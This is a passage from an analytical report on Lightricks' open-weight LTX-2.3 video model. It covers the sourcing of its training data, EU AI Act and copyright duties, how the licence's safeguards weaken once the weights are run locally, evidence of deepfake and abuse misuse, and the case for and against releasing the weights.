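The company has been more specific about its licensed footage. In December 2024, Lightricks (2024) announced that it would train its models on video from Shutterstock, whose library contains more than a billion images, videos and other items. It was the first company to do so under Shutterstock's "research license", a cheaper option for AI developers who have not yet committed to a full commercial licence. Farbman also mentioned agreements with "major broadcasters". Lightricks' *LTX Video Model Trained on 13 Billion Parameters Launched* also mentions a partnership with Getty Images and describes the company's mission as building "ethically trained" and "commercially safe" tools.

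Farbman gave a different impression in August 2026, when he spoke to Globes about training on "huge amounts of video from the internet", though he was talking about the company's training in general, not LTX-2.3 in particular.

These statements can all be true. AI developers often train a model on a very large, mixed collection first and then on a smaller set of better material. Lightricks fine-tuned LTX-Video on its most attractive clips, and professional stock footage would suit that stage well. If Lightricks used licensed footage there, "we license footage" and "we train on internet video" would describe different stages of the same training. But the licensed footage could be a small share of the total, and a user who heard only about Shutterstock and Getty would have the wrong idea of what the model was trained on.

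Stock libraries may have contributed less to LTX-2.3 than the announcements suggest, for two reasons. First, Lightricks released LTX-Video in November 2024, before the Shutterstock agreement. If the LTX-2 researchers used a subset of LTX-Video's original dataset, it would not have included footage from the agreement, although the company may have kept adding to the dataset. Second, the researchers selected clips for their sound, and much stock footage is silent or has little useful audio. Clips in which people talk, play instruments or slam doors are easier to find in broadcasts and on video websites. For LTX-2.3, Lightricks also added vertical videos, which are common on social media.

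Lightricks could settle the question by publishing how many hours of LTX-2.3's training data came from each kind of source. It could also say whether the research licence became a commercial one, and whether it respected website owners' requests not to use their content for AI when it collected video from the internet.

European law may require part of this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main websites they collected data from. The European Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-video model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. An Nvidia H100 doing 400 trillion useful calculations per second would take about 70,000 hours to reach that number:

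```
10²³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ÷ 3,600 = about 69,000 hours
```

At $2 an hour, this costs about $140,000. Lightricks spends around $50 million a year on training, so LTX-2.3 almost certainly exceeds the threshold. The Act exempts some open-source models from other duties, but not from this one. Neither the LTX-2 paper nor the licence contains such a summary.

The practical risk for users is a copyright claim. The licence provides the model "as is" and disclaims any warranty of non-infringement, so Lightricks does not promise that using it is legally safe, even though it refers to commercially safe tools in its press release. LTX also makes users responsible for ensuring that their clips don't infringe other people's rights. The risk is high if a clip closely resembles a film character and low if it shows an original character in an invented place. Companies negotiating a paid licence should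 ask whether it includes an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of such claims.

### Which safeguards survive a download

The licence forbids impersonating people without their consent, exploiting minors, harassing people, spreading false information to harm someone, and disabling any safety features. Users promise to follow these rules, but how far the rules are enforced depends on where the model runs.

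| Safeguard | On LTX's servers | On a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking prompts and clips | LTX can refuse a request | LTX does not see the request |
| Closing an account | LTX can stop a user at once | No account is needed |
| Filtering the training data | Limits what the model has learned | Remains until someone trains the model further |
| Watermarks and provenance records | LTX can add them to every clip | Depends on the software and the user |
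| Remote restriction | LTX controls access | No effect on an offline computer |
| Licence terms | Apply | Apply, if Lightricks can identify the user |

**Data filtering** is the most durable of these, because it affects the weights themselves. A model that has never seen a certain kind of image will be worse at generating it. For LTX-2.3, Lightricks has described removing clips that are unattractive, have little motion, or have silent or faulty sound. It hasn't described removing sexual content or recognisable people.

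One indirect sign suggests that Lightricks did remove explicit material. In *Some hard truths about data sourcing and the future of LTX*, a user complains on the LTX-2.3 discussion page that the company's models lack the explicit content that Chinese competitors include, and that they handle anatomy worse as a result. This is one person's impression, and poor anatomy could have other causes. Filtering is also only a partial defence for a model designed for fine-tuning, because it doesn't control the clips users train on. Lightricks advertises that training a likeness, including a voice, can take less than an hour.

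**Watermarking** can use a visible mark that shows viewers a clip is AI-generated, or an invisible signal that software can detect. A provenance record, by contrast, is information attached to a file about how it was made. HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that LTX-2 could produce deceptive content and call for "clear disclosure of synthetic origin". They leave "authenticity verification" and "improved traceability" to future work, so the paper offers no technical means of tracing a clip to the model.

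In section 6 of the licence, Lightricks reserves the right to **restrict use** that breaks the agreement, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. However, the company has no means of exercising this right over a file on someone's own disk. LTX advertises that customers can run the model fully "air-gapped", on computers with no outside connection, and LTX Desktop generates offline. The same section asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but says those who keep an older one do so at their own risk.

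Lightricks released LTX-2.5 under a new licence, dated 11 August 2026. According to *LTX-2.5 render subset*, a third-party copy of some of the model's files, section 6 now includes a duty "around watermarking and provenance". Anyone who passes on the model has to pass on this duty too. The January licence requires users to disclose that content is machine-generated but has no provenance duty. A caption under a video satisfies the January rule but disappears when someone else reposts the clip, while a hidden mark or a record in the file is more likely to stay with it.

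The new duty comes with LTX-2.5. LTX-2.3 remains under the January licence, and nothing in it suggests that a later agreement for another model changes its terms.

People who download LTX-2.5 from the official page also have to share their contact details, and Lightricks asks them to accept advertising. The details could help the company find some licensees who break the rules, but not all of them, since the licence allows users to pass on copies. The same page warns that passing on a fine-tuned version may require a paid licence. Under the January terms, people can share LoRAs for LTX-2.3 without a paid licence as long as they follow the ordinary conditions.

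All these terms are part of a contract between Lightricks and the user. Someone who finds their face in a fake video is not a party to that contract and would normally have to rely on the law instead. They could ask Lightricks to act, but the company would first need to know who made the video and that LTX-2.3 generated it.

### Evidence of misuse and the law

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, publishes the clearest figures on abusive AI video. In January 2026 it reported that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain part of an increase this large, but hardly most of it. The foundation had warned earlier that offenders were adapting freely available video models.

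In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 publicly shared add-on files for generating images of identifiable people, almost all of them women. The files had been downloaded about 15 million times, and many were intended for making sexual images. The study covered image models rather than video models, but the files are mostly LoRAs, which people also train for LTX-2.3.

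Hosted services have been misused on a large scale too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days. xAI ran Grok on its own servers, so it could have blocked those requests.

All of this evidence describes events before LTX-2.3's release in March 2026, so it can only show what people have done with similar technology. The lack of a documented case involving LTX-2.3 is weak reassurance, because people can rarely tell which model made a clip that has no watermark.

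In Liu and colleagues' tests, LTX-2.3 matched mouth shapes to speech better than any of the other 11 models. This is a concern because someone faking a statement by a real person needs accurate mouth movements more than fine texture or perfect physics. The model is weak at keeping faces consistent, which would make some fakes easier to spot, though perhaps not in a short clip on a phone.

In the United States, the main federal law on fake intimate images is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act places no duty on a company that releases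 a model. Separate federal laws on child sexual abuse material already covered computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real children.

The EU regulates the technology more directly. The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026:

- Providers of systems that generate video, sound or images must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.
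- People who use such a system professionally must disclose deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, sound or video of existing people, places or events. For obviously artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

Open-source AI is not exempt from these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable marks. LTX-2.3 was on the market before August, so a company that builds a product on it should check the amended text for the date that applies. A hobbyist who makes clips for private purposes is exempt from the disclosure rule, but the licence still requires a notice.

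The new licence for LTX-2.5 came nine days after Article 50 began to apply, and Article 50 is probably why it has a clause on watermarking. California's AI Transparency Act, due to take effect on the same day as Article 50, may be another reason. It requires companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users to mark its output, and to make licensees keep the system's ability to do so.

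A 2024 directive on violence against women also gives EU countries until June 2027 to criminalise sharing non-consensual sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Some already have such laws.

### The case for releasing the weights

Research on LTX-2.3 supports LTX's argument for open release, that outsiders make the model more useful. Jung and colleagues could switch off the connection between picture and sound only because they had the weights, and Xu and colleagues needed the weights to improve the sound through reinforcement learning. With only an API, both groups could have described the model's faults but not located or corrected them.

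Local use also protects people with legitimate secrets. A documentary maker can reconstruct a source's account without sending the source's words to a foreign company. HaCohen and colleagues mention dubbing for languages that commercial services neglect, and adding sound and speech for visually impaired audiences. Small groups can develop such tools even if no company sees a market for them, and they don't lose their work when a company retires an API.

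Researchers who build deepfake detectors also benefit. They need many examples from the models people use, and with the weights they can produce thousands of labelled clips at known settings. Detectors trained this way can still fail on new models or heavily compressed clips.

Defenders of open release also argue that withdrawing LTX-2.3 today would prevent little harm, because people who want to make fake videos can already choose from several open models, and MiniMax H3 produces clips that viewers prefer. This argument is strong for the model's pictures but weaker for its speech, where LTX-2.3 was ahead of the other models. It is also less convincing if every developer uses it, because each release can then be used to justify the next.

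The stronger objection is that releasing a model's weights is permanent. If someone finds a serious abuse of a hosted model, its operator can change the filter that day. Lightricks can publish a safer version of LTX-2.3, but it can't recall the copies people already have. A developer therefore has to do most of its work against misuse before publication, by removing material from the training data, testing what the model will generate and building in a watermark. Lightricks could have published an account of that work without losing any of the benefits of open weights.
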